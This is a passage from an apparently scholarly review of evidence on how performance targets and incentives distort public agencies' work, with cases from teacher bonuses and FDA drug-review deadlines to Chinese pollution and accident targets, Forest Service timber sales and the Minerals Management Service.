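| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bonus harms the conscientious teacher's pupils and helps the idle teacher's pupils. If drill produced 0.9 units of learning an hour, nearly as much as good teaching, the bonus would raise learning to 5.4 units and help both groups of pupils.

The school results fit this reasoning. In a national survey in India, a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suspect that exam preparation there differs little from ordinary good teaching. Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often, which may be why prizes did no visible damage even though the gains were narrow. The factory workers, by contrast, had been doing good-quality work on a flat wage before the bonus, so they had more effort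 to withdraw from quality.

Harm also depends on whether the rewarded work helps the unrewarded work or competes with it. Better reading helped Indian pupils in social studies, and shorter emergency waits apparently saved lives. At the eye clinic, new and follow-up patients competed for the same appointments, and only new patients counted towards the target. Managers may find such competition easier to predict than staff's willingness to work unpaid, since they can check which other tasks use the same rooms, hours and people.

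Gaming depended on how the measure was designed and who recorded it. In India, outside teams supervised and marked the tests, and each pupil's progress counted towards the bonus, so teachers gained little by concentrating on pupils near a pass mark. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found only two cases of cheating. English hospitals and ambulance services supplied much of the data on which the government judged them, and a one-minute delay could mean missing a target. Careful design can limit gaming, but outside examiners would not have protected the follow-up appointments at the eye clinic.

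These conditions are inferences from comparing very different studies. The factory experiment comes closest to testing one of them directly, because it gave the same kind of bonus to workers with different basic pay. Nobody has tried the Kenyan scheme with diligent teachers, or the English targets in hospitals with plenty of spare appointments.

### Harm that nobody recorded

These studies could detect crowding out only where the unrewarded task was recorded, so they compared measured tasks that earned a reward with measured tasks that did not. Staff may be least likely to neglect tasks with good records. A hospital manager, for example, knows that others will eventually see the death rate, even if it carries no bonus. Finding no harm on such measures is therefore only limited evidence that unrecorded work did not suffer.

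Even where records exist, a study may be too imprecise to rule out a serious loss. The estimated effect on Kenya's unrewarded exam was −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to +0.11, so the true effect could have been a loss as large as the gain on the rewarded exams. Glewwe and colleagues instead stress that they may have missed moderate benefits. The Indian estimates are more informative because their margins of error exclude any loss in science or social studies after two years.

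Watching staff at work can miss changes in effort too. In India, classroom observers saw no difference between schools with and without bonuses, although pupils' scores clearly differed. In interviews, 16% of teachers in bonus schools mentioned holding extra classes outside school hours, which daytime observers would not have seen, compared with 5% elsewhere. But interviews can also be unreliable. In Kenya, 75% of teachers in the prize schools said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils' reports showed no increase.

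Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a way to detect hidden gaming. Researchers calculate how closely a performance measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after the measure is tied to rewards. If the relationship weakens, staff have probably found ways to raise the measure without advancing the goal. Courty and Marschke found evidence of this in a public sector organisation. The test can reveal a bad proxy, but it requires some independent measure of the true goal and cannot supply one where none exists.

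Overseers usually have less information than researchers. Bevan and Hood note that when a hospital reports meeting its target, the government cannot tell whether all is well, other care has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures are false. Nobody systematically audited the English figures, and evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance or through particular inquiries. The harm at the eye clinic became known because staff had filled in an incident form for each patient.

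## Does safety lose when officials are judged on speed or growth?

Few agencies keep records like the eye clinic's incident forms. When safety competes with speed or growth, a delay is visible at once, but the harm from a hasty decision may take years to appear and may be impossible to trace back to that decision. The best evidence on this conflict comes from drug review in the United States and from local government in China, where officials' careers depended on economic growth and later also on pollution and accidental deaths.

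### Deadlines for drug review

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. Its critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's staff, and the agency aims to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which significantly improve on existing treatments or treat conditions that lack a satisfactory therapy, and twelve months for other drugs. Congress cut the longer deadline to ten months in 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The average can exceed the deadline because the agency sometimes meets the deadline by returning an application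 to the company for more work.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that missing a deadline and making a poor decision have very different consequences for the agency. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and missing too many put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. A poor decision may damage the agency's reputation, but that damage is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to arrive. Once a drug's deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the year's goal, so the agency has much less reason to hurry.

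The deadlines clearly affected when officials made decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and calculated each month's likelihood that the agency would approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak for priority drugs submitted before the 1992 law. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first deadline and moved to the tenth after Congress changed the law.

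It is harder to establish whether the deadlines also made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, reported more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline, and FDA officials challenged the finding that year. The 2012 article, which covers a longer period, uses 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007 to compare those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. It adjusts for the disease, the novelty of the drug, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. They had 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, but withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change that figure greatly.

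Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing causes harm late in the review, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing risks. A drug may be safe at one dose and dangerous at another, or dangerous only when taken with another medicine. Mistakes in a rushed label can therefore hurt patients even when the agency was right to approve the drug.

However, reviewers may simply finish the easy cases early, which would leave riskier drugs for the weeks before the deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) offers some support for this. Of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% had a later safety problem. These problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, so a short review is not dangerous in itself. To account for the possibility that riskier drugs are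 left until late, Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had taken about as long to review before 1992, and reached a similar result.

In the sharpest criticism, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found several clear errors in the 2012 data set and argued that its analysis left out obvious alternative causes. After they corrected the errors and added those causes, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's reply in 2008, so they had a stake in the dispute, but that does not answer their objection. The 2017 study found the same association in its own sample of drugs but did not show that haste caused it. On balance, the harm looks probable, but its size is very uncertain.

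Officials also hurry when the law doesn't require it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that December accounted for 18.6% of all approvals, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. As far as they know, none of these regulators has a formal quota for the calendar year, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

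Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The December drugs did not appear more complicated than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to benefit from a rushed review. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending reviews and lean towards approval because the number of new drugs is visible immediately, while side effects may emerge years later. By their rough calculation, rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they could not say whether the haste did more harm than good. If regulators are usually too cautious, some of the haste may have helped.

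Much of the pressure on the FDA was political, since Congress wanted faster reviews and patients' groups and companies had campaigned for them. That pressure would fall on safety because Congress could check dates much more easily than the quality of a review. A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation, since employment at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of the fees. Reviewers may still have been short of time in the last weeks before a deadline. In the spring of 2008 the agency began to apply its deadlines less strictly.

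### Growth and pollution in China

China's central government depends on local officials to carry out its policies and rewards them with promotions. For many years, economic growth mattered most in deciding who was promoted. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013) found in *Incentives and Outcomes* that Chinese cities strongly favoured transport projects over environmental ones between 2000 and 2009. Transport investment was correlated with growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Cities neglected environmental projects even though these visibly improved the environment.

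Setting a pollution target was not enough to change this. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* compares two of China's five-year plans. The plan for 2001 to 2005 limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain, but set out no consequences for leaders who missed the target. Emissions rose by 28%. The plan for 2006 to 2010 tied leaders' promotion to the target, and emissions fell by 14%. Officials could measure sulphur dioxide under both plans, so measurement difficulty cannot explain the earlier failure.

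Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, examined the same change more closely. In late 2005 the central government began judging city mayors and Party secretaries mainly on cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions. Chen and colleagues compared how different cities changed after that date, which removes the effect of trends common to all of them. The new criterion significantly reduced both emissions and GDP growth. Officials in cities already subject to special pollution controls gave up growth to meet the stricter emissions goals.

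Here the environmental duty crowded out growth. The central government's priorities had changed, and officials' careers changed with them, even though the government still wanted GDP growth and GDP was no harder to measure than before. The case therefore counts against the claim that growth always takes priority over protection. Both goals had official figures, so the case does not show what would happen to a duty that nobody could measure.

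A target can also stop working once officials are certain to meet it. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, studied cities that had to reach a minimum standard for air quality while their leaders still had strong incentives for growth. Using daily readings, they found that air quality worsened significantly once a city was certain to meet its target for the year. Managers could presumably restart idle factories at that point without putting the target at risk.

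Air quality tended to improve, however, when a city was certain to miss its target. If officials were judged only on whether they met the target, they would have no reason to keep trying at that point. Perhaps superiors punish a large failure more than a narrow one, so officials still try to reduce the shortfall. The improvement was weaker in cities under greater pressure to grow, which suggests that growth and air quality still competed.

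### Cleaner water where the stations could detect it

River pollution in China shows how officials respond when a measure covers only part of a goal. China built a national network of water-monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chose the sites for hydrological reasons such as the depth and speed of the river. In 2003 the central government set water-quality targets for the stations and began to use the readings when deciding which officials to promote. A station detects only pollution that flows down to it, so its readings can be affected by a factory just upstream but not by one just downstream.

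*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, uses this accident of geography as a natural experiment. Factories a short distance apart on the same river should be similar, so a sudden difference at the station is probably due to how officials treat them. Polluting factories immediately upstream emitted at least 57% less organic pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand, than those immediately downstream. They were also at least 24% less productive, producing less from the same labour, equipment and materials. On average, the upstream factories had one more wastewater treatment system and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year.

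Several further results tie the gap to officials' careers:

- The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries.
- It was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough to hope for career promotion, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was near the age limit of 57.
- Upstream factories paid higher pollution fees than downstream ones, although they polluted less.
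- The gap was larger around automatic stations, which send readings straight to the central government, than around stations where technicians carry out the tests.

The last result suggests that some officials had been altering the manual readings instead of cleaning the water. Better equipment made that harder, so they had to regulate factories more strictly.

The policy did reduce pollution. Average readings on a six-grade scale improved by more than 0.6 of a grade between 2002 and 2007, and national industrial emissions of organic pollution began to fall after 2003. But the policy distorted who paid and who benefited. People living downstream of a station got less protection than people living upstream, and some factories spent heavily on treatment while similar ones nearby did not. A planner who wanted the cleanest river for a given cost would have asked for cuts wherever they were cheapest.

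The choice of pollutant matters as well as the location. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues argue that the emphasis on chemical oxygen demand gave officials weak incentives to reduce other pollutants, some of them more harmful. They also found that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed polluting businesses upstream, where their waste harmed more people downstream. However, He and colleagues found signs that factories upstream of stations also released less ammonia per unit of output, although many factories had not reported the figures. Treating wastewater for one pollutant can remove another, so a target for one can help reduce both.

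Some responses were meant to lower pollution readings without reducing pollution. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* mentions concerns that local governments sprayed water near air-quality stations to lower the readings. The central government responded by transferring the stations to private operators. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes factories that release waste during rainstorms, presumably because rain dilutes it, and a study that matched rainfall with daily readings from 147 automatic stations to find out how common this was. Factories can still time their releases this way even when automatic equipment prevents technicians from altering the readings.

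Superiors who rely on such figures may promote the wrong people. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how Chinese mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to advance, but a measure they could not manipulate did not predict who advanced. Suárez Serrato and colleagues explain this with a model in which the government wants to promote able officials but underestimates how hard it is to verify their reports. The 1991 multitask model rules out this kind of mistake by the principal.

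The Chinese cases have different causes. Sulphur dioxide rose while growth had political priority and fell when the priority changed. Along the rivers, the central government wanted clean water, but the problem arose from what the monitoring stations could detect. Lack of money may have made cities less willing to cut pollution, since doing so reduced growth, but it does not explain why officials treated two neighbouring factories so differently.

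### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 China began to judge officials on safety in a similar way. The central government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths in several categories, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings and dropped off sharply above them.

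That pattern suggests manipulation, because officials cannot control accidents so precisely. Suppose each province has a ceiling of 100 deaths. Better inspections might reduce the expected number from 110 to 95, but by chance some provinces would still have 97 and others 103. If many report 99 and almost none report 101, somebody has probably left deaths out, moved them into another category or delayed recording them. Officials might also tighten inspections late in the year as the count approaches the ceiling, which would save lives but would be unlikely to keep so many provinces just below it.

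The ceilings may still have made people safer. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. Some of that drop may be real and some may be false reporting, since a mayor with more at stake has more reason both to inspect mines and to hide deaths in them. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who designs incentives for safety inspectors should expect both responses.

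Judging officials on safety can therefore draw their attention to it and also corrupt the figures. Corrupted figures let some officials advance undeservedly and make it harder for the central government to find the danger. Before the ceilings, a high number of recorded deaths in a province alerted the government to a problem. Afterwards, a low number could reflect either safe roads or manipulated records, so the government might send its inspectors to the wrong place.

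The ceilings made safety a priority, so neglect by the central government cannot explain this harm. The weakness was that officials could influence the figures on which their careers depended. Scarce resources may have increased the temptation to alter records, because changing a record costs less than repairing a road, but the clustering alone cannot show by how much.

### Why rare disasters are poor measures of performance

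A province has enough accidental deaths each year for an honest count to be somewhat informative, but a safety agency's worst failures may happen once in a generation or not at all. Suppose the chance of disaster each year is 1% under a careful agency and 2% under a careless one. If the years are independent, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% for the careful agency and 82% for the careless one.

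| Length of record | Chance of no disaster, careful agency | Chance of no disaster, careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 97% | 94% |
| 10 years | 90% | 82% |
| 50 years | 61% | 36% |

An overseer learns little about whether an agency is careful from ten years without a disaster. If the overseer initially thought the agency equally likely to be careful or careless, those ten years should raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only about 53%. The overseer would need about 290 years without a disaster to become 95% sure on this evidence alone.

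A disaster is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. After exactly one disaster in ten years, the same overseer should put the chance that the agency was careless at about 65%. More than a third of the agencies blamed for carelessness on that evidence would have been careful but unlucky.

On these figures, fear of a disaster may also do little to deter neglect. Neglect adds one percentage point a year to the chance of disaster, so the penalty for a disaster would have to be more than 100 times the yearly gain from neglect. If faster approvals bring an official praise worth a week's pay each year, a penalty of about two years' pay would be enough. If they bring a benefit worth a month's pay, the penalty would have to exceed eight years' pay. A careful official would still have a 1% chance of facing that penalty every year, and might prefer a different job. An official who stays only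 three years has a good chance of leaving before a disaster happens, whether careful or not.

Overseers can learn more by combining many similar cases. If 100 separate plants each face a 1% yearly risk of disaster, they should have about 10 disasters in a decade, compared with about 20 if the risk is 2%. An overseer who used 15 disasters as the cutoff between the two risk levels would be right about nine times in ten. The drug studies combine cases this way, but withdrawals are so rare that 337 drugs were too few to settle the argument. A regulator that oversees only a few very large risks, such as deep-water drilling or the most advanced AI, may not have enough cases to combine.

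Such a regulator has to judge safety work by more frequent events, such as inspections, repairs and near misses. Each is only a partial sign of the danger, and tying rewards to it creates a new version of the problem at the monitoring stations. Staff who lose their bonus after ten near misses have a reason to prevent the tenth and also a reason not to report it.

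## Do agencies with conflicting missions perform worse?

Drug reviewers changed their behaviour after they were given a deadline, and Chinese officials changed theirs after the criteria for promotion changed. In other agencies, one mission has dominated for decades. Biber uses the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, as his main evidence that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure when these conflict with goals that are easier to measure.

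### Timber in the national forests

In 1897 Congress directed that the national forests be managed to protect water supplies and provide timber. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 added grazing, recreation, wildlife and fish to these goals. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 told the Forest Service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals and to protect soil and scenery. Many of these goals are substitutes. For example, the Forest Service cannot clear a hillside for timber and also keep it as wilderness.

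Timber production still grew. National forests produced one to three billion board feet a year in the 1940s and sometimes more than ten billion between the 1950s and the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands* (2020). A board foot is the volume of a board one foot square and an inch thick. *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995* puts average growth from 1945 to 1970 at more than 5% a year, twice the growth rate of the US economy. In fiscal 1987, eleven years after the second law, loggers cut about 12.7 billion board feet worth roughly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Timber Cut and Sold on National Forests* (1989).

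The other goals received less attention. Biber cites a 1991 study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, which found that the service spent very little on protecting wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring it had promised in its own plans. In the Pacific Northwest, biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about the bird. In the 1920s, it had already revised its view of how to protect water supplies so that it could allow more logging in eastern Oregon and Washington. It generally set land aside for wilderness and recreation only where the land did not suit large-scale timber production.

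### Was timber favoured because it was easy to count?

The Forest Service seems to meet all the conditions of the multitask problem. Its goals competed for the same land, and timber was much easier to measure than wildlife. Until 2000, planning rules required each forest to set a specific quantity of timber for sale, but set vaguer standards for other goals, such as maintaining "viable populations" of animals. In the mid-1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Water quality was an unreliable measure of the service's work, since a neighbouring landowner could pollute a stream that the service had kept clean. Supervisors judged field staff partly by whether they met their timber quotas.

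But ease of measurement cannot explain when harvests rose and fell. Timber was as easy to count in 1935 as in 1965, and it had become no harder to count when sales later fell. The service cut little before the Second World War because demand was low and it wanted to save trees for when private forests ran out. Harvests grew after the war, when Americans began building many more homes. *Forest Service*, a 1999 report by the General Accounting Office, records that the timber offered for sale peaked at 12 billion board feet in the early 1980s and stayed high until the early 1990s. Sales later dropped by two thirds, according to the U.S. Forest Service.

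The service was also partly responsible for the difficulty of measuring wildlife, because it already favoured timber and so had a reason to leave its other goals unmeasured. Biber quotes Steven Yaffee, a historian of the owl dispute, who thought officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more" about how logging affected the bird, because knowing more could only interfere with existing plans. Some of the service's computer planning models also required a minimum amount of timber regardless of the effect on other resources.

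Congressional demand is a serious rival explanation for the Forest Service's emphasis on timber. Members of Congress and senior officials pressed the service to "get the cut out", and the Reagan administration applied the same pressure through its appointees and budgets in the 1980s. If Congress wanted timber more than wildlife, the service was obeying its principal and there was no misallocation to explain. Biber replies that much of this pressure came from the subcommittees controlling the service's budget, whose members disproportionately represented timber-producing areas. They could put timber quantities in committee reports, which the full Congress could not amend. Congress as a whole never withdrew the other goals. This reply shows that the principals disagreed, but it also means timber might have come first even if wildlife had been easy to count.

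Budget rules gave the service another reason to sell timber. By law, some of the money from timber sales went into a fund that paid for roads and for preparing and supervising sales, so fewer sales could mean fewer jobs. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Congress also favoured timber sales over all the service's other programmes when it allocated money. These incentives are compatible with the multitask explanation, which requires a reward as well as a measure. They suggest that counting timber would have mattered less if Congress had not also rewarded timber sales with funding.

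The training of foresters better explains why the service favoured timber even when it cut little. More than nine in ten of its professional staff in the 1950s were foresters, and their profession put growing timber first. Gifford Pinchot, who founded the service, had also helped create the profession and taught that forests were for use. Recruits went through a trial period that weeded out those who did not fit, followed by years of close supervision and frequent transfers. The resulting culture could harm the agency. In the 1920s and 1930s the service lost control of land on Washington's Olympic Peninsula to the Park Service because it would not put scenery ahead of timber. An agency that only wanted more land and money would probably have compromised, so this episode supports Wilson's view of missions.

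The evidence for capture is weaker. Studies in the 1980s found that local forest managers' views on logging and the environment were much closer to the timber industry's than to those of environmental groups, although another study of fewer managers found that they balanced the two sides. Even if their views matched the industry's, they might have learned them at forestry school rather than from the industry.

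Staff surveys help show whether the service favored timber because of its employees' training or because of the rewards they faced. In the early 1980s, employees generally preferred timber production to environmental protection. A survey published in 1994 found that they thought the service should focus on wildlife, recreation and similar goals, but believed timber was still its main goal. By then, their own convictions were very unlikely to be the reason timber came first. Quotas, budgets and political pressure are more likely causes.

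Biber reasonably calls the outcome "probably overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. Timber was easier to measure than wildlife, which probably made it easier for supervisors to reward timber and harder for anyone to prove that wildlife was suffering. But the case cannot show that the service would have protected more wildlife if wildlife had been easier to count.

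### Scoring every federal agency

Researchers cannot tell from a single agency whether conflicting missions usually do harm, so they have compared many agencies. This requires a common measure of performance, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget provided from 2002 to 2008 with its Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). The office's examiners worked with agencies to grade each government programme on its purpose and design, planning, management and results. The results score, which made up half of the overall grade, rated how far the programme had achieved its goals. By early 2007 the office had graded about 1,000 programmes, which accounted for about 96% of the government.

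In *Structured to Fail?*, his Harvard doctoral dissertation, Carrigan (2012) used these scores to study regulators that also have other functions. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's results scores, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets. He counted an agency as a regulator with other functions if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as making grants or providing a service directly.

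| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score (0–100) | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators with other functions | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |
| Regulators only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Non-regulators | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |

Regulators with other functions scored 9 points lower on average than all other agencies, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and for whether experts considered it liberal or conservative, and it was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same government department. That is about a fifth of the average score of regulators with other functions. Given the margin of error, the gap within departments could be as small as about 1 point or as large as about 18.

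Regulatory and other programmes both scored lower in these 38 agencies, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. If one kind of work had regularly crowded out the other, its average should have been clearly higher. The similar averages fit better with the prediction of Dewatripont and colleagues that having several missions weakens effort on all of them.

Equal averages could still hide crowding out, however. Suppose half of the agencies scored 60 on regulation and 37 on their other work, and the other half did the reverse. Both averages would be 48.5, though every agency had neglected one kind of work. Tirole's career-concerns model allows for this, because either task can become the mission. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the two scores within each agency.

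Carrigan also asked whether any mixture of functions lowers scores. He tested six other kinds of programme and found a statistically significant gap for only one. Agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal staff with other programmes scored 11 points lower. Combining research or large purchases with other work made no clear difference. He concludes that regulators have particular trouble with mixed functions. But the evidence that regulators differ from other agencies in this way is thin, because agencies that mixed loans or block grants with other work also scored about 7 or 8 points lower, though these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

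In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a broad study of federal agencies, Carrigan (2018) found that those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason was that an agency with more programmes is more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies, a conflict that a dual mandate creates by design. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poorer results. The study offers an explanation for why some combinations of missions do more harm than others. An agency that lends to farmers faces this conflict if it also fines them, but not if it also maps rivers.

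### Do unclear goals explain the gap?

Researchers in public administration usually blame the poor performance of agencies with conflicting missions on goal ambiguity, or uncertainty about what an organisation is trying to achieve, which even its staff can feel. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey studied goal ambiguity across federal agencies in two 2005 articles. They use the term "priority goal ambiguity" for the uncertainty that comes from having many goals at once.

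Chun and Rainey measured ambiguity by reading the plans and reports that agencies had to send to Congress under a 1993 law on government performance. Carrigan reports that they found regulators' missions and goals vaguer than those of other agencies. A regulator often succeeds when nothing happens, which is hard to write as a precise goal. But an agency's staff may understand a goal well even if outside readers find it vague.

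Carrigan therefore used a government survey question on whether federal employees knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. More than 200,000 employees completed the survey in each of 2006 and 2008. Their answers, in the last column of the table above, suggest that goals that are vague on paper do not necessarily confuse staff. Employees of agencies that only regulate were about as sure of how their work fitted in as employees of agencies that do not regulate. Employees of regulators with other functions were slightly less sure.

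Agencies whose staff were surer of the goals generally performed better. When the share of staff who strongly agreed was 7 percentage points higher, the agency's results score was about 4 points higher. But this did little to explain why regulators with other functions scored lower. When Carrigan took staff clarity into account, the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2. When he compared agencies within the same department, clarity made almost no difference to scores, and the whole gap remained.

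A survey question is a crude measure of ambiguity, so ambiguity may matter more than these figures indicate. Some employees may not have read their agency's goals, and others may feel sure about goals that their colleagues understand differently. Carrigan suspects that the need to coordinate different kinds of work accounts for some of what ambiguity doesn't explain. He also develops this idea in a formal model.

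### What the scores leave out

PART measured how well programmes met goals that the agencies and the White House had written down. An agency could do well only if it had goals on which it could show progress, so the scores partly reflect whether it had measurable goals. This seriously limits their use in a study of neglected work. The workplace safety inspectors Wilson described, for example, could have met a target for finding violations while missing health hazards, and might then have received a high results score.

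Carrigan considers a related objection, that regulators might score badly because their results are harder to describe. He points out that agencies that only regulate had the highest average score. This evidence is useful, but it comes from only 11 agencies. Agencies may also come to have a single clear function because their work is easy to define, in which case they would have scored well anyway.

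Politics affected the scores too. George W. Bush's administration ran PART, and agencies with a more conservative reputation received higher marks. A difference in reputation about as large as that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, slightly more than the gap Carrigan was studying. He controlled for reputation, but only with a rating that usually covered a whole department. The Cato Institute notes in a review of Carrigan's later book that the executive branch was rating its own programmes.

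Congress does not assign mandates at random. It may give several functions to one agency because the work is closely connected and hard to coordinate, and such work might go badly however many agencies shared it. If so, the performance gap overstates the harm of combining functions. Carrigan mentions that the gap would understate the harm if politicians break up the worst agencies, because the better ones would remain. Comparing agencies within a department removes some of the differences in subject and leadership, but the comparison is still not an experiment.

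The scores show that regulators with other functions reported weaker progress towards their stated goals, and combining these roles may have been part of the cause. The scores do not support the narrower claim that safety or other regulatory work suffers most.

### Oil revenue and drilling safety

The best-known case in this debate is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. It collected payments from companies that produced oil and gas on federal land, leased offshore areas to them, and regulated their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would divide the agency into three because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

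Critics argued that the revenue goal had displaced safety. The government earns more when companies produce more, and strict regulation can slow production. Revenue is also easy to count, while nobody can see an accident that an inspector prevented. Carrigan examined the agency's history and doubts this explanation.

The MMS was created because the opposite had happened at the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency that collected the payments until 1982. Its staff failed to collect much of what companies owed and did not stop some of them from taking oil without reporting it. A commission estimated the losses at several hundred million dollars a year. Money is easy to count, but the scientists neglected collecting it in favour of work that interested them more. Their case, like that of Wilson's diplomats, shows that staff can put their profession's sense of mission ahead of a goal that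 is easier to measure.

To prevent a repeat of this, the new agency kept revenue collection separate from offshore work. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado, where it managed revenue, and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, the centre of its offshore work. Among engineers and investigators, 5% worked in Colorado and 69% in Louisiana. The two groups also shared information poorly. When offshore staff received corrected production figures from a company, they did not pass them on to the staff who checked its payments. It therefore seems unlikely that inspectors were going easy on companies to help the revenue staff.

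Critics also pointed out that the agency could keep some of the money it collected, but Carrigan found that this gave it little reason to be lenient. The only money it could keep was part of the rent on areas where companies were not yet producing, so higher output from a working well added nothing to its budget. Congress also set this amount in advance. In 1998 the agency expected to collect $27 million more from the rent increase than it was allowed to spend, so one more lease would not have changed its funding.

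The small number of complaints about safety before 2010 is weak evidence that the agency regulated well. Between 1986 and 2009, the General Accounting Office, later renamed the Government Accountability Office, published 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue work and 7 mainly about its offshore work. Carrigan argues that if revenue had displaced safety, revenue collection should have gone well and regulation badly, but the complaints suggest the reverse. However, auditors can find a missing payment by checking accounts, whereas a weakness in safety may stay hidden until an accident happens. Carrigan accepts a similar point about the low number of oil spills before the disaster.

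Revenue collection may also have competed with safety for money, even if inspectors never thought about it. Adjusted for inflation, the offshore budget fell by 38% over the 15 years to 1997, and the part for regulation fell by 24%. Over the same period, revenue staff grew by 48% while offshore staff shrank by 22%. Carrigan also found that the revenue budget grew by about $9 million a year more than the offshore budget in and just after the six years when a House committee questioned the agency at hearings about its revenue problems. In other years, the two budgets' growth did not differ significantly.

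Carrigan infers from these figures that the two groups competed for resources instead of working together to raise revenue. That counts against the idea that the staff neglected safety to collect more money. But revenue collection may still have crowded out safety in Congress's budget decisions. Members of Congress could see that revenue was going uncollected, so they may have paid for more accountants at the expense of offshore work. Six years of hearings are too few to establish this, and Congress may have had other reasons for cutting the offshore budget. After Congress let the agency use more of the rent money in 1997, the budget for regulation recovered, growing 28% by 2009.

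### Leasing and safety in the same office

A second conflict existed inside the offshore group, which leased areas to oil companies and also regulated their drilling. Its staff worked closely together, again because of an earlier failure. Before 1982, one agency sold offshore leases and another supervised them. The House Appropriations Committee complained that this division had led to neglect, duplicated work and disputes over jurisdiction.

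*Structured to Fail?*, the later book version of the dissertation, separates goals from tasks to explain why such work may belong together. Carrigan points out that the tasks serving two goals can help each other even when the goals conflict. At the MMS, for example, one environmental study could inform both a decision to lease an area and a decision about how to regulate drilling there. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the tasks were partly complements, although the offshore group still had to choose between more drilling and more caution.

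Carrigan agrees that safety could lose out under this arrangement, and there are signs that it did. Some agency scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies found environmental risks. The agency began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but it did not require companies to follow the resulting standard until after the spill.

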